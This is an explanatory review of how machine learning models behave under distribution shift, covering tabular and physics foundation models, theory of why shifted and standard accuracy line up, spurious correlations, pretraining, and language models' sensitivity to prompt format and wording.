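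A typical foundation model for tables receives the labelled rows of a spreadsheet as context and predicts the labels of new rows, with no further training. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these models on three datasets from TableShift, a collection of prediction tasks with natural shifts. The models had to predict voter turnout in the American South from data on other regions, high blood lead levels in children whose households are at a different poverty level from those in the training data, and repayment of home-equity loans when the share of people who repay has changed.

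Their measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The drops under shift ranged from 0.003 to 0.060 and were largest for the lead data. Models that scored higher on familiar data also tended to score higher under shift, in the same near-proportional pattern as older methods, and their drops were no smaller. On the voting data, most models scored 0.88 to 0.90 in familiar regions and lost very little in the South.

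The study is less conclusive about why. It groups the models by whether they learned from real or synthetic tables, and the "real" group has the highest scores but also the largest average drop (0.019, against 0.012 for the synthetic group). However, it puts Google's TabFM in the real group while elsewhere describing it as trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. TabFM and another model, LimiX, needed too much computation to run on the voting data, so the group averages don't cover the same tasks either. The loan dataset has only 278 familiar test cases, so chance alone could easily move an AUC by 0.03, which is as large as many of the differences being compared. The results show that pretraining brought no obvious robustness to these tables, but they are too limited to rank the pretraining methods.

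Researchers can control test conditions much more tightly for models of physical systems, because a simulator can produce as many conditions as they want. These shifts are synthetic, unlike those in WILDS and TableShift. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied five architectures on eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, turbulence-like flows and chemical reactions. Each model takes five frames of a simulation and predicts the next ten. For each kind of dynamics, the test conditions form a grid of 25 regimes, which vary in how much the system changes between frames and how complicated its starting state is. Training covers three of the 25 regimes.

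Chu and colleagues divided the error in each new regime by the average error in the three familiar ones. In the hardest regimes the ratio reached 7 or 8, and changes in speed did far more harm than changes in the starting state. They also trained each architecture from scratch and compared it with a pretrained version of the same size. Pretraining made predictions worse in 15 of the 40 pairings of architecture and dynamics (37.5%). Larger pretrained models did worse than the small one in a quarter of cases.

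Training on more complex simulations lowered the error in familiar regimes but raised the ratio of error in new regimes to error in familiar ones. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean the model is less robust, because the ratio can rise even when predictions improve everywhere, if they improve proportionally more in familiar regimes. The pretraining result doesn't depend on this ratio, so it is harder to dismiss.

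### What the hard cases have in common

CLIP's low zero-shot scores suggest that the field datasets may be difficult because the web has fewer captioned night-time camera-trap pictures, stained slides and satellite tiles than drawings and product photographs. If that were the only reason, pretraining on images from the relevant field would solve the problem. Such pretraining does seem to help in radiology, but in EarthShift, models pretrained on satellite images were no more robust than models that weren't.

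The labels may account for some of the difference. A kidney on a CT scan has the same label in any hospital, so what a network learns about anatomy from millions of scans should apply elsewhere. Land use and wealth labels depend much more on the place. The same metal roof might cover a school or a market depending on the country, and a house that suggests wealth in one village may be ordinary in the next. This is concept shift, and a model can't learn how the labels change from more unlabelled images. Koh and colleagues likewise expected economic and cultural differences between countries to matter for PovertyMap, where a model trained on some data from the test countries reached a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 without that data.

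This is a conjecture, and the two results differ in other ways. Harsy and colleagues tested a model they had built, while Doerksen and Kerner tested a range of existing ones, and their tasks and measures have little in common. Camelyon17 is a clear exception to the conjecture, since "tumour" means the same thing at every hospital and the images differ mostly in colour. That may be why strong augmentation narrowed the spread of scores on Camelyon17 in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

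From one wildlife camera to another, the background and lighting change, and so does the mix of species, which is label shift. Suppose one species is common at the training cameras but absent from a new valley. A model that has learned to guess that species in doubtful cases will keep making that mistake in the valley, however good its visual features are. No amount of web data would reveal which animals live there, but an ecologist could find out by labelling some photographs.

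AutoFT's experiments show roughly how much a few such labels help. When AutoFT chose its training settings using photographs from familiar cameras, the small CLIP model scored 52.3 on familiar cameras and 35.8 on new ones. When it used 1,000 labelled photographs from a separate set of new cameras instead, the model scored 51.0 and 38.3. With only 200 such photographs, the model still scored 37.2 on new cameras, and 10,000 worked no better than 1,000. Settings learned on satellite images did not transfer to the wildlife task, where they gave 35.5 on new cameras, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

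## Theory: why accuracies line up, and which failures pretraining can repair

Classical learning theory gives a guarantee about distribution shift, but it is too loose to explain the baseline trend. For a model f, a training source D and a shifted source D′, it has the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d measures the distance between the two sources. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 90% standard accuracy could score anywhere from 70% to 100% under shift. The surveys of 2020 and 2021 found a far tighter pattern, with shifted accuracy both lower than standard accuracy and almost fully predictable from it. Miller and colleagues proposed a simple mathematical model that produces such a pattern.

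### A Gaussian model of the line

The model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, normally distributed around the point yμ with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x, so it is right when y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity is also normally distributed, with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The classifier's accuracy is therefore

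acc = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probit transform Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ and leaves the ratio in brackets, which compares the classifier's signal with its noise.

The shift changes the class means and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ.

Here α rescales the old means, γ rescales the noise, and β sets the size of a movement in a random direction Δ, a vector of length 1. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

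Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/(γσ))·(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. All classifiers share this slope because α and γ are the same for each of them. The slope is below 1 when the shift brings the classes closer together relative to the noise. The second term varies between classifiers because θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the random direction. The cosine between unrelated directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, so this term is nearly zero when d is large.

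Miller and colleagues simulated the model with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and d = 100,000. A classifier with 90% standard accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to 81.5% accuracy under shift. A classifier with 75% standard accuracy falls to 68.2%. If σ is 1, the random term moves the 81.5% by at most about 0.1 points, with at least 95% probability. With 100 dimensions, the same bound would be almost 4 points.

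### What moves a model off the line

In this model, effective robustness can come only from the second term. If a classifier's weights have a cosine of 0.6 with Δ, the term adds 0.3 to the probit, and the classifier with 90% standard accuracy scores 88.4% under shift instead of 81.5%. A cosine that large would practically never occur by chance in 100,000 dimensions, so the classifier needs some information about the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining data could supply it. This agrees with the experiments in which CLIP lost most of its accuracy on drawings after researchers removed drawings from its training data. Misleading information that produced a cosine of −0.6 would subtract 0.3 from the probit and lower the score to 72.5%.

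The line also breaks if the shift changes the shape of the noise. Suppose the original noise varies more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix Σ, and the shift adds equal noise of variance s² in every direction. The denominator in the accuracy formula changes from √(θᵀΣθ) to √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²). Two classifiers with the same standard accuracy can now have different accuracies under shift, because one may depend more on directions that had little noise before the shift. In this setting, Miller and colleagues found that ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, improves robustness.

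The proof covers linear classifiers on data from two Gaussian clouds, not neural networks on photographs. In the simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the proof does not cover them either. Mania and Sra offer another explanation that doesn't require Gaussian data. According to the summary in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022), a line appears if each example is about equally likely in both sources and weaker models are seldom right on examples that stronger models get wrong. Both explanations depend on the shift being mild or unrelated to what the models learned.

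### When higher standard accuracy does harm

A small change to the Gaussian model reverses the line. Suppose a classifier uses two clues, the animal's shape and the background, to decide whether a photograph shows a cow. In training, each clue has mean +1 for cows and −1 for other animals, with independent noise of variance 1. The classifier weights the shape by 1 and the background by w. The shift multiplies the mean of the background clue by r and doesn't change the shape clue, so accuracy under shift is Φ((1 + rw)/√(1 + w²)).

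| Weight on background (w) | Standard accuracy | Background slightly weaker (r = 0.75) | Half as strong (r = 0.5) | Uninformative (r = 0) | Reversed (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

Using the background raises standard accuracy, and it also raises shifted accuracy if the background is only a slightly weaker clue under shift. If the clue reverses, the classifier that does best on the standard test does no better than chance on the shifted data. Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, in which adding one more spurious feature can lower the error on familiar data and raise it on shifted data.

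They also looked for this trade-off in real data, starting with the tumour slides of Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, which differed only in their random starting point, for one to ten passes through the data. For a given network, more passes usually raised accuracy slightly at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they widened the range of models by training 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. As accuracy at the familiar hospitals increased, accuracy at the new one first rose and then fell, as in the table's column for a half-strength background.

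Earlier surveys could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten passes over the data and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trends merged into a vertical band. Keeping only the model with the highest standard accuracy also hides the trade-off. Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations in four of five further datasets, this time with ordinary training methods, but could not estimate how common such cases are. The best published methods for Camelyon17 beat their models at both the familiar hospitals and the new one, so the trade-off is not a fixed limit of the task.

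### Noisy labels

Wrong labels can also turn the slope negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which they had made the region correlate with the label. With clean labels, standard and shifted accuracy rose together. They then added label noise with probability 0.5. Higher standard accuracy now went with lower shifted accuracy among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, while the correlation stayed positive but weaker among networks that did not fit them all. The correlation also reversed in a simpler test with coloured handwritten digits once the noise was high enough.

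The explanation is that the real signal cannot account for a wrong label. To fit it anyway, a network must use irrelevant details of that example, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. On familiar data the extra weights do little damage, but a shift can push many of those features in a harmful direction at once. For a linear classifier, they prove that the chance of misclassifying a previously correct example of the positive class is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), with

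Γ = k·(τg − C/k)² / (2v²M²).

Here k is the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights. The shift pushes against those weights with average strength g and spread v, and C is the largest score the classifier gives any unshifted example. Other things being equal, Γ grows with k.

More data can make this worse. In a simulation with one useful feature and 299 irrelevant ones, larger training sets with noisy labels raised standard accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because the classifier used more of the irrelevant features to fit the additional wrong labels. With clean labels, more data raised both accuracies.

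The proof requires that the shift push against the classifier's weights and that C be small enough. In the simulation, the reversal faded as the shift became perpendicular to the weights. The satellite experiment also used very heavy noise. Web captions are noisy too, but a model trained on billions of them without memorising each one probably isn't in the regime where the slope turns negative.

### What a straight line implies about a benchmark

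Salaudeen and colleagues use a formal condition for when a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that the clean upward line disappears when this condition holds, which is why they criticize benchmarks that have one. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the condition requires the misleading correlation to reverse under shift or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the cow example, r = −1 meets the condition but r = 0.75 does not.

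Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Testing the model at a second hospital might not reveal the mistake, since treated patients there have tubes as well, but testing it on untreated patients would. More training data with the same flaw wouldn't help because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if a shortcut has the same correlation with the label in every training environment, nothing in the data shows that it is unstable.

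One can object that a correlation that holds across real hospitals and countries is useful and shouldn't be called spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that an average can hide the people for whom the correlation fails. In their chest X-ray study, better models did worse on about three quarters of the images. They also worry that training and test data may share a social bias, such as a link between gender and occupation, which would make relying on it look harmless.

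The objection still holds for a developer whose future data will resemble the benchmark, because higher standard accuracy helps there. But the line can't be relied on to hold under a shift that breaks a correlation the model uses. Teney and colleagues suggest ordering the patterns by the size of the shift, with rising lines for mild shifts, inverse or scattered patterns for larger ones, and uniformly poor accuracy for the most severe. On that view, the line for ImageNetV2 is almost perfect partly because that shift is mild.

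However, the size of a shift alone doesn't determine whether accuracies line up. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the shifted images farthest from the training images in CLIP's vector space, and accuracy on those images often still rose with standard accuracy. An unfamiliar image therefore doesn't necessarily contradict a shortcut the model has learned.

### Why pretraining helps with new inputs and not with bias

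Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data but doesn't undo a bias in those data.

Their argument starts from logistic regression, which fits weights w by minimising

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y·w·x))

over the fine-tuning examples. Each step of gradient descent changes w by adding or subtracting multiples of the inputs x. If the inputs have no component in some direction, no step can change w in that direction. Training therefore ends at

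ŵ = w* + w₀^⊥,

where w* depends only on the fine-tuning data and w₀^⊥ is the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every fine-tuning input. Pretraining affects the result only through w₀^⊥.

In the cow example, suppose a third feature represents infrared lighting and is zero in every daytime photograph. After fine-tuning on daytime photographs, the classifier keeps the weight that pretraining gave this feature, which may help it at night. But with enough data, its weight on the background ends up about equal to its weight on the animal's shape, even if the pretrained model ignored backgrounds.

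This proof covers fewer cases than people may want to apply it to. It assumes that the features are fixed, whereas fine-tuning a deep network changes them. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum, which it lacks if a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, and that training runs to convergence. Stopping early, or averaging weights as WiSE-FT does, would preserve some of the pretrained model's insensitivity to the background.

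### Tests of the distinction

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea on deep networks by altering ImageNet in four ways. They trained a vision transformer from scratch to get a baseline trend for each shift, then fine-tuned two pretrained models of the same design, one of them CLIP.

| Change | Anything new in the shifted images? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A tint that predicts the class in training but not in testing | No | Close to zero |
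| Different class frequencies | No | Close to zero |
| A random tint that training images lacked | Yes | Substantial |
| Images turned upside down | Yes | Substantial |

Making the biases stronger or weaker did not change the first two results. The class-frequency result supports the earlier suggestion that better visual features can't correct for a changed mix of species at a new wildlife camera.

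For natural shifts, Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 trained from scratch. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs. On ImageNetV2, none of the 55 scored more than 1.80 points above the trend, while some scored far above it on ImageNet-Sketch. They then trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones, and used it to split each shifted set into images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet and images that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretraining helped much more with the second group.

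On ImageNetV2, pretraining helped very little with either group, which the rule alone does not predict. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 contains more hard examples of a familiar kind. If so, difficulty is a third cause of failure, which the division into extrapolation and bias leaves out. The low scores also apply only to fully fine-tuned models, and zero-shot CLIP had a larger lead on ImageNetV2.

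*A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (Li, 2023) found that many vision models, including large foundation models, are more likely to label an ImageNet picture a carton if it has a watermark. Adding a transparent watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and by 26.7 points for ResNet-50.

### Small, unbiased fine-tuning sets

If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data may not need to be large or varied, only free of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task was to tell blond hair from other colours. 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and fail on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than the trend for models trained from scratch would predict.

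They then built a set of just 64 images by taking portraits of women and editing a copy of each to change the hair colour, so that the blond and non-blond groups differed only in hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on these images was accurate overall and much more robust, as measured by its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair colour it classified least accurately. The set contained no men, so the model had to extrapolate to them. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits were also robust, but needed many more images to reach a similar accuracy.

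This worked because the researchers knew which attribute was misleading and could edit the images to break the link. Someone who doesn't know about the chest tubes can't remove them. When people know which groups matter, an easier correction is to retrain only the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group. On FMoW satellite images, that method and CLIP pretraining each improved robustness in the worst region, and combining them worked best. The two methods mostly corrected different images, as expected if they repair different failures.

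The rule has an exception when the fine-tuning data include a few examples that contradict the shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite research in which pretraining made language models more robust to spurious correlations, apparently because pretrained models generalise better from those few counterexamples.

Pretraining does not guarantee extrapolation either. In the logistic model, the starting weights can be useless or harmful in directions that fine-tuning does not change. This may be why pretraining on ImageNet did not fix the scattered scores on Camelyon17, since ordinary photographs probably contain little information about how stains vary between laboratories.

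## Language models under changes of prompt format and wording

Typing "question" instead of "Question:" changes the input to a language model without changing what is being asked. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from all of them, including the colons and line breaks. The table shows one question in three formats.

| Format | Prompt |
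|---|---|
| Capitalised labels with colons | Question: Which of these is a mammal? Options: (A) trout (B) whale Answer: |
| Lower case without colons | question Which of these is a mammal? options (A) trout (B) whale answer |
| Upper case, dashes and Roman numerals | QUESTION - Which of these is a mammal? OPTIONS - [I] trout [II] whale ANSWER - |

The inputs differ but the right answer is the whale each time, so this is covariate shift. Rewording the question or listing the whale first also changes the input but not the right answer. Option order matters because models can favour certain labels, such as "A", regardless of the option's content. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes a correction called PriDe, which estimates this preference by reordering the options of a few questions and then removes it.

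These shifts are synthetic, since researchers create them by rewriting existing questions, but they imitate choices that users make without thinking. Deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for wording that makes a model misbehave, are a different problem. All three formats probably occur somewhere on the web, so it is debatable whether they are out-of-distribution for a language model, just as it is debatable whether sketches are out-of-distribution for CLIP.

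### Equivalent formats in 2023

The best-known measurements come from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar that builds a prompt from fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separators, the spacing, the letter case of the labels and the numbering of options, but not the words. Sclar and colleagues applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, always with the same worked examples in the same order. For each task they measured

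spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy,

taken over all the formats they tried. With only ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. For LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, it reached 76 points on one task.

Each row below shows a single change of format on a different task.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
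| Labelling two sentences A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| Changing "Passage" and "Answer" to upper case | 37.2% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the model had to sort passages into four kinds of stereotype. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels for it to score only 4.3%. The last two rows show opposite effects, and Sclar and colleagues found few general rules about which formats work. When they made two small changes in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores were in random order. A user therefore can't expect to find a good format by improving a bad one step by step.

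Testing hundreds of formats on every question would take a lot of compute, so the team used a search method, Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution for each format's accuracy. In each round it draws a random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats get most of the tests, but uncertain ones still get some. A second search finds the worst format in the same way. With 320 formats and 51,200 test answers, the estimated spread was within one point of the true one, whereas dividing the tests equally among formats gave an error of about four points.

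With this search, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the team scored the models differently. Larger models still had large spreads, as did models that received five worked examples instead of one. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on written instructions and suitable responses, didn't remove the problem either. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time.

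The format also clearly affected LLaMA-2-7B's internal vector for a prompt. A simple classifier given this vector could tell which of ten formats the prompt used with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks tested.

### Rankings that change with the wording

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the words of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, removed the incorrect ones by hand, and kept about 240 per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. They then asked whether different paraphrases rank the models in the same order, using Kendall's W:

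W = 12·Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Here n models are ranked under each of m paraphrases, Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every paraphrase gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, W was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87.

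Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in prompts lowered the average performance of one Flan-T5 model by 28% and raised that of a larger one by 46%. On one task, T0pp ranked first of 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. Those two paraphrases gave the most discordant rankings of the many pairs compared, and each paraphrase was tested on only 100 examples, so chance explains some of the change in rankings. But chance can hardly explain all of it, because the differences between paraphrases were statistically significant on 21 of 25 tasks.

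The two studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, such as Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2, which are now outdated. Their scoring has also been criticized. On the harder tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods that mark correct answers wrong. For example, a program that expects "B" will reject the reply "the whale" even if option B is the whale. On multiple-choice questions, the conventional method they examined compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, without using its written reply. A model that is about to write "The answer is B" may give "B" itself a low probability as the next token, and how low can depend on the format.

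Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They scored the replies with another language model as judge and, where possible, with conventional methods too. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the reply, and used it to classify whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

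Rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between rankings from different templates, for the same four open models under both methods.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Hua and colleagues emphasise higher figures, such as 0.90 on GPQA Diamond, but these include three proprietary models that were not in the conventional comparison. If the proprietary models nearly always beat the open ones, adding them makes any ranking look more stable. The 0.50 is also hard to interpret because small random differences can reorder models with similar scores.

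On MATH, a set of competition problems, a conventional program that recognises equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore rigid scoring, which a better program can sometimes fix without a judge.

The 2023 data allow a partial check, because Sclar and colleagues scored small format changes in two ways. When the reply had to begin with the expected answer, 24% of changes moved accuracy by at least five points. When they took the most probable valid option as the model's answer, so that a badly formatted reply could not count as a mistake, the share fell by more than half, to 11%. Some of the remaining large effects may also be artefacts, because scoring by probability made Gemma-2 look so unstable.

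Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured unreadable answers directly. Mehta put questions from seven benchmarks into five formats, including plain text and JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. The table shows the gap between the best and worst formats in accuracy and in the share of readable answers, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Range of accuracy (points) | Range of readable answers (points) |
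|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

When the prompt asked for JSON and nothing else, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence, a mark that sets off computer code in formatted text. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. To separate readability from other influences, Mehta fitted

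A = βP + α + γ + δ + ε,

where A is accuracy, P is the share of readable answers, α, γ and δ are adjustments for the model, the benchmark and the format, and ε is the remaining error. The estimate of β was 0.82, so ten more readable answers in a hundred went with about eight more correct ones. Mehta limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves little room in the format that asks for reasoning before the answer, so the ranges may be larger than they would be in normal use.

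A code fence makes no difference to a person reading the reply, but it can stop a program that expects bare JSON. Whether the scoring is too strict therefore depends on who or what will use the answer. Developers can avoid many such failures by restricting the model to tokens that keep the output valid. Mehta tested only single questions and warns that tool use over several turns may behave differently. In such tasks, a program has to read the model's output at many steps, and one unreadable call could cause the rest of the task to fail.

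### Stable averages and unstable answers

Hua and colleagues also had people check the judge on 50 questions from each benchmark, using one model's answers under all 12 templates. The model was either right under all 12 or wrong under all 12 on 73% of the questions overall, with 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond, which has much harder science questions.

They present this as further evidence that templates hardly matter. But on the other 27% of questions, whether the answer was right depended on the template. Rigid scoring can't explain these differences because people judged the answers, and random sampling can't because the models always output the most probable next token.

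The two results are compatible. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 80 out of 100 correctly with one wording, and questions 21 to 100 with another. Accuracy is 80% either way, so the standard deviation across wordings is zero, but the model gets 40 questions right under only one of the wordings. Someone comparing models on a benchmark can ignore this, but it matters to someone asking a single medical question. Wei and colleagues made the same point about altered images.

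In four models from two families, Sadrieh found that the interaction between the phrasing and the example accounted for an average of 54% of the variability per example. The share exceeded 70% on two language-understanding tasks. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example, so searching for one good prompt will not remove most of the instability.

### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

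Other tests change the content of a question but keep the method needed to solve it. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a further test, they added a detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

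| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The last two are early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that language models imitate solutions from their training data rather than reason.

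The evidence from names and numbers has not held up well. Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the original score as if that score were exact, but a score of 87% on 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly seven points. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and fitted

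log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁·V + u,

where V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, and u is the difficulty of the template they share. The effect of new versions, b₁, was statistically significant for only eight models. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers. After they added the size of the numbers to the formula, the effect was no longer significant in half of those eight models.

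A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. Most of the 25 models in the first study scored lower on the new versions. But they all answered the same originals, so if those happened to have easier numbers, all the models would have scored lower on the new versions. The reanalysis covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and it doesn't test adding irrelevant details to the questions, which had lowered scores far more.

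*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated that test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the original questions with irrelevant details were not public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems. The new details lowered accuracy about as much as the originals had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each detail was irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, the three models lost between zero and two points, which could be due to chance.

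GPT-4o is the most informative case because it lost 32 points in the original study. If it loses almost nothing on the checked questions, newer training can't explain the difference. The post's explanation is that a sensible reader assumes a detail has a purpose, so subtracting the small kiwis is a reasonable guess about what the questioner wants.

This explanation fits some mistakes better than others. In another 2024 problem, the solver must work out what a shopper should pay at today's prices, and the text adds that prices were 10% cheaper last year. The o1-preview model mistakenly applied this as a discount. The check in the 2026 test excluded a similar detail, about a sale price last month, as ambiguous. It may therefore have removed some of the details most likely to mislead a careless solver and left those that models easily recognise as irrelevant. Giving the same questions to people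 would show which details are ambiguous.

Newer models show encouraging results on plain rewording. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on rephrased high-school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell 9 to 11% for smaller models and also dropped for some stronger ones, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

### Whether scale, post-training or scoring explains the improvement

Better scoring explains much of the apparent improvement in average accuracy. Gemma-2's standard deviation fell from 28 points to 0.5 when only the scoring changed. Scoring does not explain everything, however. Qwen-2.5-72B barely varied under the same strict scoring program that made Phi-4 appear to perform very badly, so Qwen must have followed the formatting instructions much better than Phi-4.

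The evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompts is mixed. Sadrieh cites measurements by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-chat to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell as models in the same series grew. Mistral-7B, the smallest model in Mehta's comparison, varied less than two larger ones. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts, in which more capable models were less sensitive but not immune. It points out that such studies did not vary the number of instructions or the length of the context along with the format, so they give little guidance about long conversations.

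If larger models lose less accuracy when prompts change, part of the reason may be that they start out more accurate. The same drop in accuracy on the logit scale is fewer percentage points for a more accurate model, as with image models that have no effective robustness.

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, probably accounts for more of the real improvement. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found that instruction-tuned and chat models were less sensitive than the pretrained base models they came from. A single worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially. Hua and colleagues note that instruction-tuning collections deliberately include many templates. Large-scale pretraining alone therefore left models sensitive to prompt changes, and later training reduced that sensitivity, although Sclar and colleagues'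 results show that early instruction tuning did not remove it.

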